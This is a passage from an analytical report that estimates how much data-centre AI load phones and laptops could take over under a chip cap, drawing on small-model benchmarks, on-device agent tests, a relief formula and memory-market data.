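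Bigger machines also account for some of the progress the study reports. The best single local model of 2023 covered 23.2% of queries. Its 2024 successor covered 48.7%, and the share reached 71.3% the year after. Over those years the reference machine's memory grew from 24 GB to 48 GB to 128 GB, and the 2025 model had 15 times as many parameters as the 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Models of a fixed size improved more slowly, but still substantially. Qwen3-4B scored 49.3% on the main test in 2025, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B scored a year earlier with twice as many parameters.

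### Phone models in 2026

Newer models that run on phones are much better. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4, a family of open models, and it builds Gemini Nano 4 on the two smallest, E2B and E4B. The "E" stands for "effective", because some of the parameters each model stores take fewer computing resources to use than the rest. Yang and colleagues list 4.6 billion parameters for the language part of E2B. Google gives the size of E2B's file as 2.58 GB and has tested the model on devices including a Samsung S26 Ultra and an iPhone 17 Pro.

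Google DeepMind gave every version the same tests. The version with 31 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, so it suits a good gaming graphics card or a laptop with plenty of memory.

| Test | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general exam questions) | 60.0% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 85.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
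| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 89.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 44.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| τ²-bench (customer service with software tools) | 24.5% | 42.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

The phone versions come closest to the larger models on general exam questions. They fall furthest behind in mathematics and tool use, where an answer depends on many correct steps in a row. E2B completes about a third as many τ²-bench tasks as the 31B model.

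Memory seems to be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Another version, the 26B A4B, has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token, and Google DeepMind says it runs almost as fast as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 82.3% on GPQA Diamond and 88.3% on AIME, close to the 31B's scores. But it needs about 13 GB of memory at 4 bits, too much for most phones unless they keep part of the model in flash storage, as Apple does with its own 20-billion-parameter model.

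Apple's results can't go in the table because they are based on graders' preferences, which don't put its models on a common scale with other companies' models. Apple's standard on-device model has 3 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to score far above E4B.

None of the Gemma models was at the frontier even when Google released them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many difficult tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June 2026 and the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. Gemma 4 E4B scored 18.8 in May, according to *Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning)* (Design for Online, 2026), a review that reproduces Artificial Analysis's data. The two sets of scores may come from different versions of the index, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a change of version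 is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

These tests are much harder than ordinary requests, and a model that scores 18.8 points can still summarise an email well. But Design for Online says E4B has "limited practical utility for business applications".

### Agents

A small difference in accuracy at each step can greatly change how often an agent finishes a long task, because each action depends on the ones before. If neither can recover from mistakes, a model that chooses correctly 95% of the time would finish 60% of ten-step jobs and 21% of thirty-step jobs, while a frontier model that is right 99% of the time would finish 90% and 74%.

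*Intelligence per Watt* excludes agents, long-term planning and long documents from its main results, and acknowledges that local models trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points on such work.

A small check added to the study later used 245 agent tasks to test whether the differences between local and cloud hardware also held for agents. MiniMax-M2.5, a large open model, completed 39.7% of a set of command-line tasks on a server with eight H100s and 37.5% on the desktop Mac. On a set of general research tasks that required tools, it completed 16.4% on the server and 14.2% on the Mac. The model therefore scored only about 2 points lower on the Mac in both sets. But the check included no frontier models, so it doesn't show how much better they would have done, and MiniMax-M2.5 is far too large for a phone.

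For phones, the most direct evidence comes from *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (Dong and Jiang, 2026). Dong and Jiang ran agents on a Xiaomi 17, a recent flagship, and tested them on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 everyday tasks in Android apps. The Xiaomi did all the agents' computation, while the apps ran in a simulated phone on a PC to make the tests repeatable.

A conventional agent reads a description of the screen, writes out its reasoning and then writes an action. This suits phones badly. With the model in this study, Qwen3-4B, the Xiaomi's NPU could read about 80 tokens in the time it took to write one. Dong and Jiang therefore built a system, DroidPrefill, that does as little writing as possible:

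1. Software lists the actions available on the current screen, such as tapping a button or going back, and gives each a letter.
2. The model reads the task, a shortened description of the screen, a brief record of earlier steps and the list of actions.
3. The software checks which letter the model would be most likely to write next. If one is clearly ahead, the phone carries out that action immediately.
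4. If none is, the model writes a short note on what remains to be done and what the screen shows, and then chooses.
5. The model composes text only when the action needs it, for instance to fill in a form.

The next table compares this with other agents on the same phone, all using the open-source llama.cpp software.

| Agent | Model | Easy tasks completed | Medium and hard tasks completed | Seconds per step |
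|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, reads screen text | Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 5.5% | 34.8 |
| V-Droid, scores a list of actions | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B | 26.2% | 3.6% | 13.3 |
| Conventional, sees screenshots only | Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.8% | 7.3% | 16.1 |
| DroidPrefill, reads screen text | Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 7.3% | 5.2 |
| DroidPrefill, also sees screenshots | Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.1% | 5.5% | 37.5 |

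Better software nearly tripled the success rate on easy tasks and made each step almost seven times as fast, with the same model on the same phone. On AndroidWorld's 55 harder tasks, the success rate rose only from 5.5% to 7.3%, or from three tasks completed to four. Dong and Jiang conclude that the small model's own reasoning and planning set the limit.

Overall, the best system completed about 27 of the 116 tasks, or 23%, which is too unreliable for most people to leave it unsupervised. A fine-tuned model might do better, since Dong and Jiang mostly used models as released. The software matters too. DroidPrefill completed only 23.0% of easy tasks with Qualcomm's own package, possibly because that package also rounds the model's intermediate values.

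Screenshots did not help either. The phone took more than 80 seconds to process a full-size screenshot, so the researchers shrank each one to 512 by 512 pixels, which blurs small buttons and text. Larger models on servers can use the full image.

### How far consumer hardware lags behind the frontier

Models that match today's frontier will eventually run on cheaper machines. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

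This is still the latest estimate for a consumer card in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Its more recent estimates cover open models of any size, which in May 2026 trailed the best closed models by four months on average. That gap doesn't show what devices can run, because the best open models mostly need data-centre hardware. Kimi K2.6, for example, has 500 GB of parameters. Running these models in the cloud still requires accelerators.

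A forecast by a developer of local AI suggests a longer lag for gaming cards. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. According to yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. If both are right, the card will reach GPT-5.4's level at least 21 months after that model's release, about twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Osman's and Epoch AI's estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because they use different tests and Osman's is a prediction.

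Phones lag further, because the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and the iPhone 16 Pro has a quarter of that. A rough estimate is possible from how quickly models shrink:

- Qwen3-4B matched a model of twice its size from the year before. At that rate, a model needs two years to shrink to a quarter of its size.
- Gemma 4 E4B beat Gemma 3 27B, Google's much larger model of 2025, on every test that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports for both. At that rate, one year is enough. This comparison flatters the newer model, which reasons before it answers, while the older one did not.

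Adding one to two years to Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months puts a flagship phone about one and a half to three years behind the frontier. This estimate is extrapolated from two pairs of models. Older or cheaper phones would be further behind.

### Whether small models will catch up

People who expect devices to take over most AI work can point to the improvement in small models. In October 2023, Mistral 7B, a model slightly too large for most phones, scored 25% on MMLU-Pro in Epoch AI's data. Gemma 4 E4B scores 69.4%. If small models keep matching the best models of a few years earlier, phones will run models roughly as good as today's best before 2030.

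Some tasks need only a small model. Summarising an email in 2029 will be about as difficult as it is in 2026, so once a phone does it well enough, its owner has little reason to send the job to a data centre again. *Intelligence per Watt* cites OpenAI's finding that 77% of ChatGPT requests are for practical guidance, information or writing, and argues that these don't require a frontier model. But these categories describe a request's subject rather than its difficulty, and "practical guidance" could mean a recipe or a difficult tax question.

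Other demands grow as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, even though it caused a sensation in January 2025. By August 2026, they judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic's annual revenue to more than $65 billion. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but it is plausible that most of that spending went on work that even the best open models of early 2025 could not do.

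A phone that in 2027 can match the AI models of early 2025 would therefore be very good at what people wanted from AI in 2025, but it still couldn't do much of the work that takes up data-centre capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that demand grows tenfold each year. If new uses caused all of that growth, the uses that existed a year ago would account for only a tenth of today's tokens, and a model one year behind the frontier could take over at most that tenth. The true share is higher, because part of the growth comes from more people making familiar kinds of request. But the models that run on phones are more than one year behind, so they could take over less than a model with a one-year lag.

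In *Machines that think*, Bosch (2026), a professor and consultant, doubts that waiting for better models will solve the problem, and argues that memory holds devices back because the price of a phone limits how much a manufacturer can put in. The Gemma scores support part of this argument. The 26B A4B does little more arithmetic per token than a phone model and scores far higher, so a phone with enough spare memory would close much of the gap. Quality is still an obstacle for the phones people own now, but cheaper memory might remove it sooner than better training would.

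If a chip cap slowed the development of frontier models, small models would have longer to approach them, and people's expectations might rise more slowly too. However, developers also train small models in data centres, and *Intelligence per Watt* attributes some of these models' progress to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. With fewer accelerators and slower progress in large models, small models would probably improve more slowly too, perhaps after a year or two in which developers distilled the frontier models that already existed.

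## How much data-centre load would be removed

The requests that a phone or laptop can handle tend to be the ones that need the least computing, so counting requests overstates how many accelerators would become free.

### Requests and computing

OpenAI's usage data show how far the two measures can diverge. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

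| Users, June 2026 | Share who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex tokens per Codex user, relative to ChatGPT tokens per average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% | at least 20 times |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | about 10 times |
| OpenAI's staff | nearly all | 99.8% | about 500 times |

Agents use so many tokens because they work in a loop. An agent reads some files, runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and the model needs the whole history again at each step. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) compares models writing logical rules for answering questions about images, either in one reply or as agents working for up to an hour. The paper says the agents used 100 to 10,000 times as many tokens, but its own counts for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus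 4.7 show a gap of about 40 to 200 times. Most of the agents' tokens were input tokens.

Each output token also takes more chip time when the input is long. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if every prompt had 8,000 tokens. They could generate 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of coding agents, and only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. An answer of the same length therefore takes 3.3 times as much chip time with a 25,000-token prompt as with an 8,000-token one, and 40 times as much with a 128,000-token prompt.

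Light requests use little data-centre capacity. Google handles 1.2 billion tokens a second, about a quarter of one estimate of the world's total, and search summaries probably account for much of that. Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of those tokens are output, which is less than 1% of what the Blackwell chips could generate with short prompts, even if a trillion-parameter model answered every request. Real servers would need more chips than that to handle peaks in demand, but moving all of Google's search summaries to phones would still free only a small fraction of the world's accelerators.

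### The relief formula

The share of data-centre computing that devices would remove is:

R = i × w × t

- *i* is the share of data-centre computing that goes to inference.
- *w* is the share of that inference computing which small models could do.
- *t* is the share of the suitable work that people actually move to devices.

Removing a share R of the work from data centres multiplies the country's effective capacity, the total work it can support with the same accelerators, by 1/(1 − R). If demand grows *g*-fold a year, it uses up this gain in ln(1/(1 − R)) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

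Both cases below use two-thirds for *i*, Deloitte's estimate for 2026. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the main estimate assumes demand grows at that rate.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Inference share of computing (*i*) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share small models could do (*w*) | 15% | 60% |
| Share actually moved (*t*) | 50% | 80% |
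| **Relief (R)** | **5%** | **32%** |
| Effective capacity | 1.05 times | 1.47 times |
| Time bought if demand grows 3.3-fold a year | about two weeks | about four months |
| Time bought at 2.5-fold a year | about three weeks | five months |
| Time bought at tenfold a year | eight days | two months |

The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's more recent estimate of growth in the capacity added each quarter, and the tenfold rate is its estimate of growth in token demand. A cap might slow demand by raising prices, which would make the relief last longer. But even in the high case, the relief would postpone a shortage by only months.

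Two-thirds may be too high for *i*, at least for frontier developers. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 computing costs at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference took about 40% of the total. At that share, relief falls to 3% in the low case and 19% in the high case. Anthropic's revenue has grown greatly since then, so inference may now take a larger share.

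The formula also leaves out the capacity of the devices. Removing 32% of the load from a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents means replacing 6.4 million of them. A billion phones writing short answers for 5% of the day would replace only about 200,000, or 1% of the stock, even if each answer replaced one from a model seven times as large. Epoch AI's calibration suggests that real accelerators achieve about 30% of their rated memory speed, so the phones might replace 3% of the stock. The high case would therefore need laptops, desktops or parked cars to work for many hours a day, or data centres that use their chips much less efficiently than these figures assume.

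### How much inference small models could do

No company publishes a breakdown of its inference computing by task, so *w* has to be estimated indirectly. OpenAI's token shares give a rough starting point. Suppose ChatGPT requests have 8,000-token prompts and Codex requests have 25,000-token prompts, so that each Codex output token takes 3.3 times as much chip time. Chat would then account for 60% of the computing for individual users and 15% for organisations. If small models could do all of the chat and none of the agent work, *w* would be 60% in the high case and 15% in the low case.

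Both assumptions are too simple. In the week before 11 June, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, such as a web search, and many others involved hard questions. Codex does some jobs that a small model could manage, and 39.7% of its turns used no tool. The calculation also assumes that both products use models of the same size and process every prompt from scratch.

That last assumption matters because agents reuse much of their input. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. PPC Land adds that agents' token use there had grown about 14-fold since February 2026, and that over 85% of it came from cached prompts, meaning text for which the provider had already stored intermediate results. If agents use five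 times as many tokens as people but only 15% of the agents' tokens are new, agents account for about 43% of newly processed tokens, assuming that people's requests use no caching.

Cached tokens need less computation than new ones, but their key-value caches still take up memory. SemiAnalysis says long agent conversations strain accelerators' high-bandwidth memory for this reason. Agents' share of computing is therefore probably between their share of new tokens and their share of all tokens.

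OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and the service handles only about 1% of the world's inference, according to SaaStr, a publication for software companies. But OpenAI's data from larger businesses show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June. The top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Businesses that use AI heavily therefore increasingly dominate the total, and a phone can take over little of what they do.

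Some evidence also supports a higher *w*. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that creative roleplay and coding were unusually popular. Roleplay seldom needs a frontier model. The researchers could not read the conversations, so they relied on automatic labels for about 0.25% of them, based on the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

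The investor Tunguz reports that in August 2026, 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art. Six of these models handled most of the traffic, and they scored about 77% as high as the best model at a fortieth of its price. This suggests that many customers already accept a weaker model when it is much cheaper. But a cheap model can still be far too large for a phone. These models' share of computing is also probably much smaller than 84%. If they cost $0.50 per million tokens and the rest cost $20, they would account for only 12% of spending, though spending is only a loose guide to computing because prices include profit margins.

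These figures cover only language models, which are part of the load. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest includes computing for smaller language-model companies, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates, recommender systems used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. A phone could do the last step, ranking a few hundred posts, but it could not store and search everything on Instagram. Small models can already generate images on PCs. Video needs much more computing, and there is no reliable figure for its share of the total.

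An estimate of 60% for *w* therefore looks like an upper limit. It would require most inference to resemble individuals' chats, and small models to handle nearly all of those chats. The true figure is probably closer to 15%, and it may be falling, since the number of weekly users of Codex, a coding agent, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. It would rise again if small models learned to do agents' simpler steps.

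The value of *t* is even harder to estimate because no one has measured it. It depends on how many people own a capable device, whether their apps support local models, and whether they accept slower answers and shorter battery life. Employers would also have to let staff use their own machines or buy them better ones. A cap could raise *t* by making cloud services more expensive.

### What routing could save

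The best-known estimate of savings comes from *Intelligence per Watt*, which simulated a hybrid system handling 80.2 million queries, meant to represent a day's traffic. Four small models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, ran on desktop Macs, and Qwen3-235B ran on Nvidia H200 accelerators. The paper compared this system with sending every query to Qwen3-235B.

| Router accuracy | Less computing | Less energy | Lower cost |
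|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.7% | 48.4% | 44.5% |
| 80% | 61.8% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| 100% | 77.3% | 80.4% | 73.8% |

The 80% router would imply relief of 41% (2/3 × 61.8%), more than in the high case, if all inference resembled these queries and the savings all came from data centres. But the results cover only single-turn queries, and several features of the simulation make them a poor guide to total demand.

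When the router failed to find the smallest capable model, the system sent the query to the large one, so errors used extra computing but never produced a bad answer. A real router will also send some hard questions to a small model. Its users will then either accept a worse answer or send the question to the data centre as well.

The comparison also uses a wasteful baseline in which the largest model answers every query. OpenRouter traffic shows that many customers have already moved work to cheaper cloud models. Moving that work to laptops would free only the small amount of accelerator time those models use.

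Agents cause a different problem, because a router can't easily hand a phone one step in the middle of a task. The data centre has already processed the earlier steps and stored the results. Even within a data centre, SemiAnalysis says, providers try to send each conversation back to the machine that holds its stored text. A phone that took over one simple step would first have to read the whole history. A OnePlus 15 running a 3-billion-parameter model read 886 tokens a second, and at that speed 25,000 tokens would take 28 seconds and 128,000 would take more than two minutes. Giving the phone a whole task would make more sense, but small models complete few of those.

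Running the same model, data-centre chips achieved at least 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt in tests that handled one query at a time. They also finished sooner, so the gap in energy per query was wider. Nvidia's B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient as the Mac, and a SambaNova chip was 6.5 to 7.4 times as efficient. Processing queries in batches would widen the gap further. The 80.4% energy saving therefore comes from using smaller models, and running them on Macs instead of data-centre chips reduces it.

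### What would happen to freed capacity

A chip cap that restrains a country leaves some demand for computing unmet, so if devices took over some of the data centres' work, the freed accelerators would soon be used for something else. Even without a cap, AI companies quickly take up whatever capacity is available. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely causes of a roughly 30% rise that year in the hourly price of using an accelerator.

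Training can also use capacity that customers leave idle. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If phones handled more of the daytime chat, the company could start training earlier in the day. Axios also describes AI as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. The cost of computing is falling, but use is growing faster, so total spending is rising.

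OpenAI's staff have almost free access to AI, with no limits on how much they use. Johnston and colleagues report that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. Better models and encouragement from colleagues explain part of this growth, and staff at few other workplaces are so enthusiastic about AI. But the growth suggests that demand for agents could absorb a 47% gain in effective capacity without much difficulty.

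Running this work on people's own devices would reduce the cap's damage to the economy. People would still get their summaries and translations, and data centres could sell the freed time to customers who would otherwise have gone without, starting with those willing to pay most. The cap might also last longer, since governments find it easier to keep an agreement that does less damage. But the gain would happen only once. If demand kept growing while the stock of accelerators stayed fixed, the shortage would return to its old level within months and then get worse.

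The effect on safety depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap is meant to slow the development of more capable models, a small amount of relief can matter a great deal, because training and research use only one-third of all computing when *i* is two-thirds. If all the freed accelerators went to training and research, the computing available for them would grow by R/(1 − *i*), which is 15% in the low case and 96% in the high case, where relief is 32%.

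Using the freed accelerators for more inference would not necessarily avoid the problem, because AI companies also use agents to do research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

Negotiators could allow for this by setting the cap lower from the start. To cancel out the relief, they would lower it by 5% in the low case and 32% in the high case. But if they planned for the high case and people moved little work to devices, the country would lose almost a third of its permitted accelerators, and its phones and laptops would replace very little of that capacity.

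## What chip and memory shortages have done so far

No country has had a chip cap, but US export controls have left China short of accelerators for several years. If scarcity moves AI onto phones and laptops, some sign of it should have appeared in China. The worldwide memory shortage that began in late 2025 is also relevant, because phones and accelerators need memory from the same factories.

### China's search for more accelerators

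Demand for AI computing in China was 417% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while supply was 128% higher, according to Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026). The figures come from a state-backed research institute. If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would have covered only 44% of demand by early 2026. The shortage hit leading model developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Chinese AI companies call the lack of chips their main bottleneck, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS.

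Most of the response has been to find more accelerators. Chinese chipmakers are booming, and Caixin reports that any that can secure factory capacity is practically sure of customers. CNAS averaged two estimates to put China's 2026 production at about 390,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of what the country had at the end of 2025. It added that production could be much higher if China obtained more high-bandwidth memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, Chinese chips still fall short of Nvidia's for training but have begun to compete for inference.

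Some of the scarcity is China's own choice. In January 2026, the United States agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China chips equivalent to up to 900,000 H200s, more than twice China's expected production for the year. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the authorities told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. CNAS thinks these restrictions may be meant partly to keep up demand for domestic chips.

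Chinese companies also rent accelerators in other countries, and smugglers bring others into China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) mentions allegations that Malaysia and Singapore serve as grey markets. CNAS considers it virtually impossible to stop barred users from using exported chips through the cloud.

Workshops in China rebuild gaming graphics cards for servers, often with more memory and a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit in one machine. This moves consumer hardware into data centres, the reverse of what advocates of on-device AI expect. Much of the appeal is probably due to batching, which lets a server process many users' requests together.

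The other main response has been to get more out of each chip. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says that China, constrained largely by export controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap open models that come close to the frontier. Chatham House adds that more efficient models can run on a wider variety of devices. This links scarce chips to on-device AI indirectly, but the best Chinese open models are still far too large for a phone. Dunnmon and colleagues describe China's strategy as a bet on cheap power, domestic accelerators and efficient open models, and do not mention devices as part of it.

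A chip cap would close off several of these options.

| Response | Would it still work under a chip cap? |
|---|---|
| Making accelerators at home | No, if the cap counts every accelerator wherever it was made |
| Renting accelerators abroad | Only from a country with no cap or with capacity to spare |
| Rebuilding gaming cards for servers | Only if the cap leaves out gaming cards |
| Using more efficient models | Yes |
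| Running models on devices | Yes, if the cap leaves out devices |

A capped country would therefore probably turn to devices more than China has. China's supply of AI computing more than doubled in a year despite a severe shortage. Under a binding cap, a country's supply could grow only as fast as companies replaced old accelerators with more productive ones.

### AI on Chinese phones

There is no reliable figure for the share of Chinese AI use that runs on devices, but the government wants more AI devices. Its "AI Plus" guideline sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The targets are over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* interprets the penetration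 rate as a rate of use, meaning that AI assistants and agents should become as common as mobile payments.

That target does not require the model to run on the device. A phone whose assistant sends every request to a data centre would help meet it, and wider use of agents would probably add to data centres' load.

Chinese companies are working on models that run on devices, but the explanations for this rarely mention a shortage of accelerators:

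- Caixin's *Chinese AI Chip Startups Look Beyond the Cloud to Edge Devices* (2026) reports that chip start-ups are turning to robots and smart hardware because competition in the cloud market has intensified. This sits oddly with a market in which chipmakers can sell whatever they produce, but small companies may be losing the contest for factory capacity.
- 姬 (2026), in *云边端协同下 端侧AI如何定位？*, an article in a newspaper that China's industry ministry supervises, names saving money as an important motive for device makers.
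- Counterpoint Research's *Bigger or Smaller?* (2025) credits DeepSeek's efficient models with convincing phone makers that agents could run on a phone.
- Phone brands need a reason for people to upgrade. Liang (2026), in *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*, calls AI the industry's preferred growth story at a time of falling sales.

Saving money could be an indirect response to scarcity, since a shortage makes accelerator time more expensive. But 姬 also finds that over the year to February 2026, fewer people in the industry argued for running everything possible on the device, and more favoured dividing the work with the cloud.

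Chinese carmakers have installed fast AI chips too, but for driving, which never ran in data centres.

### Competition for memory

Phones and PCs use DRAM as their working memory. The high-bandwidth memory in accelerators is made of stacked DRAM chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply of both. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), from the market research firm IDC, calls this a "zero-sum game", in which each silicon wafer used for an Nvidia chip's memory is unavailable for phones and laptops. AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM and NAND flash storage.

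Processors also compete for factory capacity. TSMC makes both Nvidia's accelerators and the main chips in most flagship phones. According to CNAS, TSMC's chief executive said its capacity for advanced chips was "about three times short" of demand.

Data centres have outbid device makers for memory. AI orders and supply agreements now account for about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to an IDC forecast reported in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Memory prices rose from $2.80 per gigabyte in 2025 to $12 in the second quarter of 2026, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *智慧型手機晶片出貨量下滑15%，記憶體危機持續惡化* (2026). Memory now makes up 30–40% of the cost of a phone's parts, up from 10–15%, and costs more than the processor. Prices were still rising in the third quarter, though more slowly, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High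 of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

These prices make it much harder to build phones that can run larger models. The 13 GB of memory that the 26B A4B version of Gemma 4 needs would have cost about $36 in 2025 and $156 in mid-2026.

### Fewer phones, with less memory in the good ones

The next table gives IDC's December 2026 figures, including forecasts for 2026 and 2027. The PC total for 2025 and the average prices before 2027 are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

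| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |

The fall in phone shipments is less bad for on-device AI than it looks, because it is concentrated in cheap phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop is larger than the expected fall in total phone shipments, so shipments of more expensive phones would rise by about 5%, from 734 million to 773 million. Some of those will be cheap models whose price has risen above $200. But shipments of phone chips that can run generative AI rose 24% in the first half of 2026, while shipments of all phone chips fell 15%, according to 台灣產經新聞網, which cites Counterpoint Research.

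Memory per phone has also changed unevenly. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) finds that fewer high-end phones have 16 GB and that 12 GB is becoming standard, while mid-range phones are going back to 8 GB. The average still rises 10% in 2026, to 8.5 GB, because makers are dropping models with 2 or 3 GB, even though memory is falling in the phones best suited to AI. Before Google launched the Pixel 11, for example, supply-chain sources said it would cut the base memory of some models from 16 GB to 12 GB.

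TrendForce also expects phone brands to ask app developers to use less memory and to offer more services that depend on the cloud. So in this shortage, AI demand has pushed some phone makers to rely more on data centres.

The memory shortage affects PCs too. Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs need at least 16 GB of memory, and many of the better AI PCs were moving to 32 GB or more when memory prices rose. IDC warned in December 2025 that PC makers might have to put less memory in new machines just as local models began to need more.

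The shortage is also making phones in emerging markets scarcer and more expensive. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, expected shipments there to fall by over 20% in 2026. Shipments of phones under $100 had already fallen almost 60% in the second quarter. This weakens the suggestion in GZERO Media's *The geopolitics of on-device AI* that poorer countries could skip expensive data centres and rely on AI-capable devices, much as some went straight to mobile phones without building landlines.

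### What factories would do under a cap

A cap could reverse this competition, because memory makers would lose some of their best customers and have more capacity for phones and PCs if countries could install few new accelerators. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to start falling in early 2028 if growth in server shipments slows, according to the Japanese site すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). A worldwide freeze on accelerators would slow that growth far more sharply.

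AI orders take about half of memory capacity, and all other products share the rest. If memory makers could switch all of the AI half to those products, they could roughly double the memory in every phone, PC and car at current sales, but the real gain would be smaller.

A cap in one country would free little memory, because manufacturers sell worldwide and data centres elsewhere would buy the memory that the capped country did not. Even under an international cap measured in H100-equivalents, data centres could replace their accelerators with chips that have the same total processing performance but much more memory, which would sustain demand for high-bandwidth memory.

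Relief could also be slow to reach buyers. Many of the AI industry's supply agreements run for several years, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) reports that IDC's analysts do not expect PC sales to recover even if AI demand cools.

Phones don't necessarily get much memory even when it is cheap. In 2025, when memory cost less than a quarter of its mid-2026 price, the average phone had about 7.7 GB. If the average kept growing by 10% a year, it would take more than six years to reach 16 GB. But a cap would give phone makers a stronger reason to add memory than they had in 2025, because cloud AI would cost more.

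A gigabyte of memory also supports less AI work in a phone than in a data centre. The rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's example has as much memory as about 1,600 average phones and generates about 400,000 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model. If all 1,600 phones matched the OnePlus 15's best speed with a 3-billion-parameter model, they would generate about 50,000 tokens a second in total. High-bandwidth memory takes more silicon per gigabyte than phone memory, which narrows the gap, but the phones would be idle for most of the day, which widens it.

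### How long people keep their devices

New phones help only once people buy them. Replacing the world's roughly 4.5 billion smartphones would take about three and a half years at the 2025 rate of sales, and nearly five years at the rate IDC forecasts for 2027. Replacing any given number of PCs would take 30% longer than in 2025.

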